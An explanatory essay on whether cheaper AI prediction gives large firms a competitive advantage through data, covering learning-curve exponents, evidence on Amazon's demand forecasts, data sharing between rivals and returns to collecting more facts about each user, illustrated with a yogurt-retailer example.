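# Does cheaper prediction favour large firms? AI, data advantages and competition

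## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning is a family of statistical methods that computers use to make predictions by learning from past examples. The predictions usually become more accurate with more examples, and large firms tend to have more of them, so some economists expect machine learning to strengthen firms that are already large. Others think the effect is small or temporary, or expect small firms to gain most. The answer matters to competition authorities because they have to decide whether a large firm's store of data is a reason to act.

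A chain with a thousand shops and a retailer with five both sell yogurt. Each must order stock for next week, and each loses money if it orders too much or too little, because unsold yogurt is thrown away and shoppers who find empty shelves go elsewhere. The chain can train a forecasting model on sales from a thousand shops, in all weathers and at many prices. The small retailer has data from far fewer hot weekends and price cuts. If the chain therefore forecasts better, it wastes less, so it can charge less and attract shoppers from its rival. Their purchases give the chain more sales data, which it can use to improve its forecasts again.

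Size would help the chain even if more data didn't make its forecasts more accurate. Suppose a forecasting system costs $50,000 a year to run and saves any retailer 1% of its yogurt sales. A chain that sells $100 million of yogurt would save $1 million, so it installs the system. Five shops that sell $500,000 between them would save only $5,000, so they don't. This is an ordinary economy of scale, and it would disappear if somebody rented out the same system for $1,000 a year. Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing this kind of advantage from one that comes from data.

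### AI as cheaper prediction

The usual starting point is *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, in which the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2016) described AI as a fall in the cost of one input, prediction. They use the word broadly to mean using information one has to produce information one lacks. The missing information need not be about the future, so translating a Spanish web page and making a diagnosis both count as prediction.

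When an input becomes cheap, people use more of it, including in places where nobody used it before. Semiconductors did this for arithmetic, first making accounting cheaper and later allowing calculation to replace film and chemicals in photography. The argument is that prediction would follow the same course. Inventory management and demand forecasting were already prediction problems and would get cheaper. Driving became one when engineers stopped writing a rule for every situation on the road and had a computer predict what a human driver would do.

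When something gets cheaper, its substitutes lose value, as film chemicals did, and its complements, the things people use with it, gain value. Human skill at forecasting is a substitute for machine prediction. Judgment, by which the three economists mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth, is a complement, because a retailer with a forecast still has to decide how many wasted pots are as bad as one empty shelf. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) found in a formal model that this holds so long as judgment is not too difficult. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*, Agrawal also listed data and the actions that follow a prediction as complements.

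The argument links cheaper prediction to large firms through data, which complement prediction and so become more valuable as it gets cheaper. But data in general may become more valuable without any particular owner gaining much. *Is your data really oil?* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives the example of a yogurt vendor, whose ten years of sales records are worth less when many other vendors hold similar records.

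### A general-purpose technology

The argument reaches beyond groceries because many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, a category that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in the 1990s and that also includes the steam engine and electricity. Many industries use such a technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further innovation in the industries that use it. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) applies these three criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, judged from early evidence that generative AI appears to meet all three.

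Because the technology is widely used, any advantage it gives data-rich firms could appear across the whole economy. It is harder to tell whether the other two features favour those firms. An ordinary invention stops giving anyone an advantage once everyone has it, but a technology that keeps improving keeps reopening the gap between quick and slow adopters. It also gives latecomers repeated chances to catch up by skipping a generation. Users have to innovate around the technology before they benefit from it, so the firms best able to reorganise may gain more than those with the most data.

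### Training, input and feedback data

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI*, distinguish training, input and feedback data using the example of a home security company. More than 97% of burglar alarms are false, and the company must decide each time whether to send a guard. To build a model that tells real alarms from false ones, it needs training data, in this case a large table with a row for every past alarm, giving the sensor readings at the time and whether there was an intruder. To use the model when a new alarm goes off, it needs input data, which are the motion and camera readings from that house. Feedback data are the outcomes the company collects once the model is in use, which it can use to train the model further.

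For the yogurt sellers, training data are past sales with their prices and temperatures. Input data are this week's stock, prices and weather forecast, and feedback data are the sales recorded by the end of the week. In *Is your data really oil?* Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that training data bring a one-time benefit, while the daily flow of data from a running business brings a lasting one. A start-up could buy records of past yogurt sales and train a good model, but it could not manage a supply chain without current data from shops.

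That argument explains why existing retailers have an advantage over outsiders. It does much less to explain why big retailers would have one over small ones, because the five-shop firm's own tills supply all the input data it needs for its orders. The chain still gets more feedback, since it observes results from a thousand shops every week and its rival observes results from five. Whether the other 995 shops improve a forecast by much is a statistical question.

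### Why firms can share data and often refuse

The same essay compares training data to oil that a firm burns in use. The comparison fits in one respect, since a firm that has trained its model on last year's sales gains little by doing so again. But the records are still there, and a second firm could learn just as much from them. Economists call such a good non-rival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast data with a kilogram of rice, which only one person can eat, and study how the rules on who owns data affect output, privacy and consumers' welfare. In the simplest version of their model, a firm with L workers and D data produces

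Y = D^η × L,

where η (eta) stands for how much data matter. Doubling the workers alone doubles output. Doubling workers and data together more than doubles it: if η were 0.1, output would rise by a factor of about 2.14. The reason is that one body of driving data trains a system that can run in a single car or in a million.

In this model, D includes data from a firm's own customers and whatever share of other firms' data it can use. Physically, that share could be 100%, but owners keep it low by restricting access. An engineer who changes employer takes ideas along, but a company can encrypt its files and monitor who opens them. So, as Jones and Tonetti observe, the methods of machine learning are public, while each maker of self-driving cars gathers its own driving data and keeps them. In the United States, copyright does not cover raw facts such as the entries in a telephone directory,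 but Varian (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, points out that a supplier can get some legal protection by writing a contract that forbids resale. He thinks it is more useful to ask who has access to data than who owns them.

A firm may also refuse a trade that would improve its own predictions. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to fear of creative destruction, since the buyer might use the data to displace the seller. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) models this conflict. Sharing always makes a firm's predictions more precise, but the firm can lose market share if its competitors' predictions also become too precise. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) represent the reluctance to trade as a loss of data. A firm that sells data in their model loses a fraction of what it sells, so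 a firm with 1,000 records that sells 200 at a loss rate of 10% keeps the equivalent of 980. The lost 20 represent weaker market power, privacy rules or the expense of the deal. Without some such loss, every firm in the model would sell all its data to every other firm, which real firms do not do.

### The argument in five links

Put together, the case that cheaper prediction favours large firms needs five claims:

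1. Predictions become more accurate with more data.
2. Large firms have more data.
3. Greater accuracy is worth more to a large firm, or wins it customers.
4. Rivals cannot get equivalent data.
5. The advantage outlasts the spread of the technology.

More data stop helping once the remaining error is chance. No sales history could have predicted that a coach party would empty the yogurt shelf on a Tuesday, and this irreducible error is the same for a chain as for a corner shop. Well before that point, each extra record may add less than the one before. Varian holds that data have diminishing returns like any other input, and Farboodi and Veldkamp write that most of the predictive value comes from the first few observations. In practice, the claim about accuracy fails if records from five shops are enough to forecast nearly as well as anyone can.

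Being larger also doesn't guarantee that a firm has more useful data. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the amount of data a firm collects equals its output multiplied by how much it records per unit sold. A small online grocer that logs every click could therefore collect more data than a bigger chain that keeps only daily totals. A firm must also be able to use its data. Varian says that connecting a company's old, incompatible systems is often the most expensive part of the job, and that a company with huge amounts of data and nobody to analyse them gets no value from them. A firm can also start without data. Google had no speech data when it began work on voice recognition, so it launched a telephone directory that people could talk to and trained its system on millions of their requests.

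The claim about what accuracy is worth combines two mechanisms, saving money and winning customers, and either can fail without the other. Better forecasts save a large seller more money because it applies them to more sales, but only if they change what it does. A shop that must order yogurt by the full crate gains nothing from learning that it will sell 97 pots rather than 96. Winning customers is harder because shoppers don't see forecasts. They see prices and full shelves, which they compare with those of nearby shops. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) stresses that market shares depend on relative performance, so two chains that improve equally may take no customers from each other.

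Rivals can use different data if they yield equally good predictions. Weather records and holiday calendars are open to everyone. Governments publish statistics, brokers sell customer lists, and a wholesaler that supplies hundreds of small shops could pool their order data. In the economic model in *Data and Inequality* (2026), as more firms obtain data, the profit gap between firms with and without data shrinks. The argument that data are scarce is strongest when only one firm's service generates them and that firm declines to sell them.

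As for the last claim, a large firm's lead may be only temporary. Varian imagines an oil-change business that wants to greet returning drivers by name, by matching licence plates to its customer list. At first only a large chain can afford to write the software, but then a third party sells it to everyone as a cheap app. By 2018 cloud companies were charging about a tenth of a cent to recognise an image. The lead fades if late adopters can rent what early adopters had to build, though it may last if they also need private records or rare skills.

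A large firm can have an advantage even if one step in the argument fails. If accuracy stopped rising with data, for example, the chain could still spread the cost of its forecasting system over more yogurt than a small firm could. The finding that large firms gain more from AI is therefore weak evidence that data are the cause.

### Cost advantages, barriers to entry and harm

If all five claims hold for yogurt, the chain has a cost advantage, meaning it can supply a pot for less than its rival can. Whether it also has a barrier to entry depends on whether a newcomer could reach the same cost by making the same investment. A barrier to entry is an obstacle that a newcomer must overcome and the established firm does not face. One relevant factor is minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm's average cost is about as low as it can get. By Varian's reasoning, this size is large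 where every firm has to develop its own customised system, and small where firms can buy the service ready-made.

The usual statistics on concentration and market power cannot show on their own whether consumers are harmed. Concentration is the extent to which a few firms make most of an industry's sales. Economists measure it by the largest firm's share or by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four chains have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, the index is 0.30. If their shares change to 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, it rises to about 0.38. Market power, the ability to hold a price above cost, is commonly measured by the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Suppose better forecasting cuts the leading chain's marginal cost per pot from 80 cents to 70, and the chain lowers its price from $1.00 to 95 cents. Its markup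 rises from 1.25 to about 1.36 and concentration probably rises too, yet shoppers pay less. They would lose only if the chain later raised its price or let quality fall, and a barrier to entry would allow it to do so without attracting a new competitor.

Farboodi and Veldkamp give a theoretical version of the same caution. In their model, data are non-rival, can bring increasing returns and are a by-product of selling, yet the outcome is efficient. Increasing returns from data therefore need not harm anyone by themselves. But the model assumes many firms that take prices as given, so it cannot show that a dominant firm with the same data would do no harm.

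### The main positions

Those who expect concentration think that data help a firm attract customers, who then supply more data, so an early lead grows. Sceptics such as Varian, who wrote as a full-time employee of Google, reply that returns to data diminish and that skill is the scarcer input. A third group expects rented and freely downloadable models to spread the gains to small firms. Farboodi and Veldkamp's model does not fit neatly with any of these views, because it has increasing returns while data are scarce and diminishing returns in the long run. Jones and Tonetti worry less about firm size than about useful data not being shared, and would give consumers the right to sell their own data. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) distinguishes firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Among users, it describes opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for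 firms that were already more capable.

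## How accuracy changes as examples are added

A learning curve relates a model's error on new cases to the number of examples it learned from. It shows, for instance, how much better forecasts are with records from a thousand shops than with records from five. Most economists in this dispute expect the curve to flatten. How quickly it flattens matters more than whether it does, because the speed determines how much more accurate the firm with more data will be when both firms have plenty.

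### The square-root law

Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 pots of yogurt a day, and daily sales vary by chance with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 pots. Even the best possible forecast, 100 pots every day, will miss by about 20 pots, which is called the irreducible error.

The retailer doesn't know that the true average is 100, so it estimates it by averaging sales over N past days. Unusually busy and unusually quiet days partly cancel out. If the days are independent, their variances add up, so total sales over N days have a variance of N × 20² and a standard deviation of 20√N. Dividing by N gives the typical error in the estimated average, 20/√N, which is 10 pots after four days, 2 after 100 days and 0.2 after 10,000. Halving this second kind of error, called estimation error, takes four times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes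 a hundred times as much.

Tomorrow's chance variation has nothing to do with the mistake in the estimate, so the squares of the two errors add:

expected squared error = σ² + σ²/N,

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of daily sales. The squared estimation error falls as 1/N, and the estimation error itself as 1/√N. With 100 days of records the sum is 400 + 4, which means a typical miss of 20.1 pots. A retailer with unlimited records would miss by 20. In a problem this simple, a corner shop with a few months of sales data forecasts almost as well as anyone can.

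Real forecasts also depend on prices, weather, holidays and other factors, and the model has to estimate an effect for each. In an ordinary linear regression with p effects, the estimation term grows to roughly σ²p/N. A retailer with 50 effects to estimate would need about 5,000 days of records to do as well as the simple shop did with 100, but the estimation term would still roughly halve each time the number of records doubled.

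Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, collected cases in which more data makes a model worse on average. Some models become unstable when they have about as many examples as variables, then recover as more examples are added. Others get worse and never recover, which can happen when a model is too simple to represent the true pattern and is trained on a different measure from the one used to judge it.

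### Slower learning in practice

A more general formula covers both the square-root law and slower kinds of learning:

error = E + A × N^(−α).

E is the irreducible error. The rest is called reducible error. A sets its overall level, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how fast it falls as examples are added. Under the square-root law, α is 0.5. A curve of this form is called a power law.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured α for deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. They trained networks on increasingly large samples of the same data, roughly doubling the sample each time, and looked for the best model size at each step. They found that α was about 0.31 for classifying images, 0.30 for recognising speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.07 for predicting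 the next word in a text, whereas earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Halving the reducible error takes ten times as much data when α is 0.30 and more than 200 times as much when it is 0.13.

They also found that the power law describes only the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, the image models did little better than guessing. With enough examples, the curve should flatten as only irreducible error remains, but none of the real applications they tested had reached that point.

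*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made such curves a planning tool for AI companies. It measured language models by their loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. Loss fell as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, so doubling the text cut loss by about 6%.

That figure now looks too low as a measure of how fast reducible error falls, because the formula had no term for irreducible error. If irreducible error sets a floor of 1.5, and ten times more text lowers loss from 2.5 to 2.0, the part above the floor halves, which gives an exponent of 0.30. Ignoring the floor would give a drop of only 20% and an exponent of 0.10. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor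 of two in one family of models, although they showed this for model size rather than the amount of data.

Estimates of the exponent that include a floor are higher. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for an exponent of about one third for data. They cite the Chinchilla language models of 2022, for which the original researchers reported 0.28 and a later replication found 0.37. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found 0.23 to 0.24 with much less text. Language models therefore seem to improve faster with data than the 2020 figure implied, but still much more slowly than the square-root law predicts.

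Researchers disagree about why learning is slow. One explanation starts from how often different situations occur. In a model by Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, a learner knows what to do in a situation once it has met it. If situation k has probability p_k, the chance that the next situation is still unfamiliar after t examples is

Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^t,

where Σ means the sum over all situations. With 100 equally likely situations, this chance is 37% after 100 examples and below 1% after 500. Learning is slower when a few situations are common and a great many are rare. If the probability of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the unfamiliar share falls as a power law with exponent a/(1+a), which is one third when a is 0.5. A yogurt seller soon learns about ordinary Tuesdays but may wait years for a heatwave during a school holiday,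 and a chain with shops in many towns will have seen more of these. The model exaggerates the difficulty, since it leaves out generalisation. A real forecasting model can learn something about hot Sundays from hot Saturdays.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) traced slow learning to the square-root law. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and a model can't use a relation until it stands out from the sampling noise, which falls as one over the square root of the amount of text. Relations with words further back therefore take more data to detect, and they improve the prediction less. From two measured properties of the text, the researchers calculated exponents for how quickly models learn as text is added: 0.185 for a collection of simple machine-written stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles.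 Models they trained from scratch learned at about those rates, on far less text than commercial models use.

Liu and Gore instead attribute the exponent to the mathematical step by which language models turn scores into probabilities. If they are right, the exponent for language is a poor guide to the exponent for yogurt. If the exponent depends on the properties of the data, large firms should have a bigger advantage in some markets than in others. We can't tell which explanation is right from the shape of a curve because, as Novikov points out, different mechanisms produce curves that look the same.

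Most firms' records are tables rather than text, so *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* is closer to the retailer's problem. In it, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), of the Russian search company Yandex and HSE University, took eight prediction tasks, including delivery times, bank fraud and flight delays, and increased the training data step by step from 10,000 examples to as many as ten million. On many tasks, predictions were still improving at the largest sizes. On a financial-market task the gains largely stopped at around one million examples, and on a weather task they shrank near the top of the range. On several of these tasks, then, a firm with 10,000 records could have added many times that number before more data stopped helping.

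The researchers mostly tested predictions on data from a later period than the training data. When they tuned simple neural networks to do well on the earlier period, adding data beyond about a million examples sometimes improved predictions for that period but worsened them for the later one. Tuning on data that resembled the later period largely prevented this.

### What the exponent does to a large firm's lead

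Suppose a prediction has 10 percentage points of reducible error when a firm has 100 examples. The table shows how much reducible error remains at different exponents for a small firm with 10,000 examples and a large firm with a million.

| Exponent | Small firm (10,000 examples) | Large firm (1,000,000 examples) | Large firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square-root law) | 1.0 points | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
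| 0.3 | 2.5 points | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.1 | 6.3 points | 4.0 points | 2.3 points |

Returns to data diminish in every row. At an exponent of 0.1, going from 100 examples to 10,000 removes 3.7 points of error, or about 0.37 points per thousand extra examples. Going from 10,000 to a million removes another 2.3 points, or about 0.002 per thousand. Yet the large firm's lead is more than twice what it would be under the square-root law. Error falls faster under that law, so the small firm has already removed nearly all the error that data can remove, and the large firm has little left to gain.

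Slow learning also preserves more of the lead as both firms grow. If each collects a hundred times more data, the lead under the square-root law shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.09. With an exponent of 0.1, it shrinks only from 2.3 points to about 1.5. Diminishing returns therefore don't imply that a large firm's advantage is small.

With these numbers, the large firm's lead is greatest, at 2.5 points, when the exponent is about 0.15. Slower learning than that reduces the lead, to only 0.4 points at an exponent of 0.01, because extra data barely help any firm. The comparison also depends on whether the lead is measured in points or as a ratio. Under the square-root law the large firm has a tenth of the small firm's reducible error, while at an exponent of 0.1 it has nearly two thirds. A business that loses money on each wrong prediction should care about the difference in points, and about whether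 two points matter when the irreducible error is perhaps 20.

The example also assumes that one exponent holds across a ten-thousandfold range of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against this because a power law is a local description, and its slope may differ outside the range where it was measured. A firm that has measured its own curve between 10,000 and 100,000 records can't be sure how accurate its predictions would be with ten million.

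### Forecasts at Amazon

The most direct evidence from inside a large retailer comes from *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018), which covers five years of Amazon's weekly demand forecasts in 36 product lines, from groceries to shoes. Of the four authors, Patrick Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, Junichi Suzuki worked there, and Victor Chernozhukov and Ali Hortaçsu did the research as independent contractors for the company. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

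The study measures data in two directions. T is the number of weeks for which Amazon has sold a product. N, which stood for examples above, here means the number of products in the same category. In the theoretical model, demand for a product depends on influences that the whole category shares, such as season and fashion, and on how strongly that particular product responds to them. Sales of many products in the same week reveal the shared influences, with an error of about 1/√N. Many weeks of sales of one product reveal its own response, with an error of about 1/√T. The probability of a large forecasting error is then at most

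Λ + C(1/√N + 1/√T),

where Λ (lambda) reflects irreducible error and C is a constant.

The two kinds of data can't fully replace each other. For a yogurt with 25 weeks of sales in a category of 10,000 products, the sum in brackets is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. Doubling the number of products lowers it only to about 0.207, while doubling the weeks lowers it to about 0.151. The authors expect real learning to be slower, with exponents below one half. If every product followed its own pattern, adding products would not help.

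To test the theory, the researchers counted a forecast as a large error if its percentage error was among the largest 30%. They followed about 6,000 electronics products between December 2012 and June 2017. Large errors were 34 percentage points less likely for products with about four to five years of history than for products in their first 20 weeks. But Amazon was improving its forecasting system as these products aged, so some of the difference may have come from the better system. When the researchers allowed for changes in average accuracy from week to week, the difference shrank to about 5 points. They think the true effect of a longer history lies between the two figures.

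Adding more electronics products brought no clear improvement, and in some versions of the analysis the largest categories did slightly worse. The pattern was similar in most of the other 35 product lines. In a few, including clothing and shoes, large errors became 30 to 50 percentage points less likely as a very small category grew, and then the gains stopped. The forecasting team told the researchers that it didn't use all the data to train its models, and that it often saw a growing range of products as an engineering problem rather than a benefit. Many new products also sell nothing for a time, so they provide little useful training data. Bajari and colleagues published a short version in 2019 with the same main findings: longer histories improved accuracy, but adding products made almost no difference.

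Even after the researchers allowed for both kinds of data, forecasts improved over the years. They attribute this mostly to better models, better computing, and trial and error. That is plausible, but they didn't measure these factors separately, and they acknowledge that changes in the mix of products could also have contributed.

These results count against the idea that a retailer forecasts better simply by stocking more kinds of goods. They are weaker evidence about whether a large chain has an advantage over a small one. If a five-shop retailer and a large chain have both sold the same yogurt for four years, they have the same number of weeks of history, so the gains from a longer history (T) favour established sellers over newcomers, whatever their size. The chain has far more data than its small rival because more of its shops sell each product and more customers buy it, but neither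 T nor the number of products (N) counts those shops or customers.

The paper deals with sales volume only in theory. Its model assumes that chance shocks are the same percentage of sales for a retailer that sells ten pots as for one that sells 10,000, so selling more of a product does not change the percentage error of its forecast. But if shoppers decide independently, their whims partly cancel out in a large total, and the larger retailer's sales are easier to predict in percentage terms. This would help the larger retailer plan its total stock even if both retailers had perfect models.

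Bajari and colleagues limit their conclusions to demand forecasting and don't claim that their estimates show cause and effect. They had no data from a smaller competitor, so their evidence is only about what Amazon gains from adding to its own data. The gap between Amazon and a small shop could be larger or smaller than that suggests.

### Do algorithms matter more than data?

Varian, who was Google's chief economist, used two examples from image recognition to argue that returns to data diminish and that other things matter more than data. One was Stanford Dogs, a set of 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds. Models identified the breeds more accurately when trained on more images, but each addition improved accuracy less than the one before.

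The dog photographs show diminishing returns, but we can't infer from this whether a large firm's lead is small, because every exponent in the table above produces a curve that flattens. The set also contains only about 170 images per breed, so it can't show what a firm would gain from thousands.

Varian's other example was ImageNet, a competition to recognise objects in photographs. The winning error rate fell over several years although the number of training images stayed the same, so more data can't explain the improvement. He concluded that better algorithms, hardware and expertise had been "much more important" than the number of observations.

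A competition that holds the amount of data fixed can't measure the effect of adding more. Hestness and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet pictures and found an exponent of 0.31, which means that ten times as many pictures roughly halved the error. *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Gupta, 2017), published the same year by a team at Google, noted that the largest training sets had stayed at about a million images while models grew. The team trained on 300 million images and found that performance kept rising by roughly equal steps each time the data multiplied by the same factor, even though about a fifth of the labels were noisy.

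The Google experiment also suggests that data and algorithms are complements. On a test of finding objects in pictures, the extra images improved a large network's score by 3% and a smaller network's by 1.87%, so a firm with a huge data set but an inadequate model would have missed part of the benefit. Google had built the larger data set for its own use, whereas ImageNet was open to every team. Because all the teams in the ImageNet competition had the same data, it was bound to reward better methods.

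Bajari and colleagues also cite a 2014 article by Varian suggesting that Google used samples of only 0.1% of its data to run its decision systems. Google therefore seems to have had more data than it needed for those systems. But 0.1% of a billion records is still a million, which may be far more than a small firm has.

Better methods can nevertheless make up for a shortage of data. Kim and colleagues trained several language models on 200 million tokens (words or fragments of words), took steps to reduce memorisation, and averaged the models' predictions. They estimated that the usual method would need about five times as much text to do as well. In another test, they gave an existing model extra training on mathematical text. Averaging the predictions of eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens gave slightly higher scores than one version trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion. These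 gains required a lot of extra computing, so a small firm would need money or cheap computing to copy them.

By this measure, a firm with a hundredth of its rival's data would need nearly three fivefold improvements to catch up, and its rival would have to adopt none of them. If both firms adopt a better method, the gap usually narrows but doesn't disappear. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the whole learning curve but left its exponent unchanged, and Kim and colleagues' methods had nearly the same exponent as the standard method. Suppose a new method removes a third of both firms' reducible error. In the table's row with an exponent of 0.3, the small firm's error falls from 2.5 points to 1.7 and the large firm's from 0.6 to 0.4, so the lead shrinks from 1.9 points to about 1.3.

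Rubachev and colleagues found much the same with business data. Better methods still beat worse ones when both had millions of examples, and more data generally helped, whatever the method. A small retailer with a skilled analyst can therefore forecast better than a careless chain, but only until the chain hires someone equally good or installs the same software.

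## More facts about each user, and data that ages

A learning curve measures data by the number of examples, but two retailers with a million sales records each can have data that are not equally useful. One may know only the product, price and date of each sale, while the other also knows who the buyer was and what else that person buys. One retailer's records may be from this year and the other's from ten years ago. Both differences affect whether a large firm has an advantage.

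*Economies of scope in data aggregation* (Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2023) compares a data set to a spreadsheet. Each row is an observation, such as one customer, and each column is a variable, a fact recorded about every customer. Learning curves show how predictions change as the number of rows, N, grows. Increasing the number of columns, K, can also improve predictions. For example, a table of yogurt prices and a table of quantities sold show how shoppers react to a price cut only when the two are joined. The researchers call this gain an economy of scope in data aggregation. It differs from the older kind, in which a firm saves money by using one thing for several purposes, such as using the same sales records to order stock and plan deliveries.

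### Why extra facts can bring increasing returns

Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, studied the effect of columns alone. He assumed a firm with so many customers that it knows exactly how every pair of variables is related. Only the number of facts it has about a person then limits how accurately it can predict that person's behaviour. He measured error by conditional variance, the variation that remains among people who are alike in every fact the firm knows. If the total variation is 1, the error is 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation the facts explain.

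How much a second fact adds depends on how it relates to the first. Suppose household size and spending on cereal each have a correlation of 0.3 with yogurt purchases, so each alone explains 0.3², or 9%, of the variation. If the two facts are uncorrelated, together they explain 18%. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they explain only 12%, because they partly repeat the same information, an overlap statisticians call collinearity. If their correlation is −0.5, they explain 36%. In that case larger households tend to spend less on cereal, which hides part of each fact's effect until the firm knows both.

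Schaefer drew the correlations at random. When they average zero, facts that overlap are about as common as facts that reveal each other's effects, but the second kind adds more than the first takes away. In the yogurt example, the average of 12% and 36% is 24%, which is more than 18%. He proved that this leads to increasing returns:

expected R² with k facts = k × Var(ρ) × the average of 1/(1 − R² with k − 1 facts).

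Here ρ (rho) is a correlation, and Var(ρ), the variance of the correlations, equals the share that a single fact explains on average. The last factor is above 1 once the firm has any useful facts, and it grows as they explain more, so each new fact adds more than the one before. If one fact explains 1% on average, ten explain about 11% and twenty about 27%. Without the last factor, they would explain 10% and 20%.

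Facts about people often overlap, however. Income, postcode and type of car are all signs of wealth. For correlations that don't average zero, Schaefer relied on simulations, using 100 variables with an average correlation of 0.5. At first each new fact reduced the error by less than the one before, because it mostly repeated what the firm already knew. Once the firm had enough facts to account for what they all had in common, the remaining correlations averaged about zero and returns began to increase. Returns diminished throughout only when the correlations were all nearly identical, because there was then little to learn beyond what the facts had in common.

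### A test with film ratings

Schaefer also tested the idea on a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,701 films on the website MovieLens. Each film counts as a variable, because a person's rating of it is a fact about that person. He could not add the same films to everybody's record, because no film had a rating from every user, so he released the ratings gradually in random order. He retrained a standard recommendation model whenever another hundred films had reached 100 ratings each. He had held back one rating per person, which the model then predicted. He repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

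Returns were still increasing at 2,000 films, close to the most that the data allowed. Schaefer's abstract describes them as increasing throughout, but his results section reports an early stretch of decreasing returns, as in the simulations. The later steps also added more ratings than the earlier ones, so part of the gain could have come from extra examples. Schaefer replies that the square root of the number of ratings still grew by less with each step, so under the square-root law extra examples alone would have brought diminishing returns. The number of ratings therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, although the test can't fully separate the effect of adding rows from that of adding columns.

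The theory's most relevant assumption for firm size is that the number of customers is unlimited. A firm that uses 500 facts about each customer to make a prediction has to estimate 500 effects. With 5,000 customers, estimating them by linear regression would add about a tenth to the squared error that would remain if the effects were known exactly. With five million customers, it would add a negligible amount. So increasing returns to facts may be available mainly to firms that already have many customers.

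Schaefer also assumes that the firm learns facts in random order. A firm that asked its most informative question first would make its biggest gains early and could see diminishing returns. He thinks firms can control the order only imperfectly, because users choose what to click or rate, and a fact that helps with one prediction may be useless for another. He leaves open whether more complex recommendation systems would show the same pattern. In his model, enough facts remove all error, but in practice some error always remains, so the increasing returns must end at some point.

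### What other measurements found

Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues kept the number of observations fixed and added variables, which is close to the experiment needed to test Schaefer's theory. They joined answers from a Dutch household survey to official records of prescribed medicines, giving 807 variables and 22,792 observations. They trained models to predict how healthy people considered themselves and how far health problems limited their activities. They added variables at random, 5% of the total at a time, and used a score that penalised both false alarms and missed cases.

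A 1% increase in the number of variables raised the score by 0.087% to 0.132%. At that rate, doubling the variables would raise the score by about 6% to 10%. The gain was larger when the researchers first removed variables that closely resembled others, which supports Schaefer's account of collinearity. Returns increased until the models used about three quarters of the variables, then diminished.

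Schaefer cites this study in support of increasing returns, but its pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in his simulations with overlapping facts, where returns decreased first and increased later. The two results may be compatible. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues excluded models with 10% or fewer of the variables because their scores fluctuated too much, so they could have missed an early stretch of decreasing returns. With only about 28 observations per variable, estimation error might also explain why the gains shrank at the end. The researchers also dropped two outcomes that were more objective, including chronic lung disease, because the results varied too unevenly for their statistical method, so the evidence for increasing returns rests on two fairly subjective questions.

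In *Recommender systems and the value of user data*, Lee and Wright (2021) used more than four million joke ratings and found decreasing returns to facts about each user. Schaefer points out that they considered only nine variables, perhaps too few to reach the point where returns start to increase. That is possible, but a study of nine variables can't test it. The same explanation is harder to apply to a study of web tracking by Ullrich and colleagues (2024), which used many variables and still found decreasing returns, though the decrease was weaker than for extra observations. Schaefer suggests that those variables may have been highly collinear, with very similar correlations. Taken together, the measurements show that returns to facts about each user don't always diminish, but not that they usually increase.

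### Do facts make examples more or less valuable?

In *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025), rows and columns appear in one formula. Let S be the share of the variation that a firm's facts could explain if it had unlimited examples, and n the number of examples it has. With total variation again set to 1, the data reduce squared error by approximately

S / (1 + (1/S − 1)/n).

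More examples bring the firm closer to S but can't take it beyond S, so returns to examples diminish. Better facts raise S and also make the relationship easier to learn from few examples. If a firm with 100 examples raises S from 1% to 2%, it gets about 2.7 times the benefit from its data. For a firm with 10,000 examples, the benefit only doubles, because it had little left to learn about the relationship. In this model, increasing returns to facts fade as a firm gains customers. In Schaefer's model they persist however many customers the firm has, because they come from correlations between facts, which Colla Rizzi assumes are absent.

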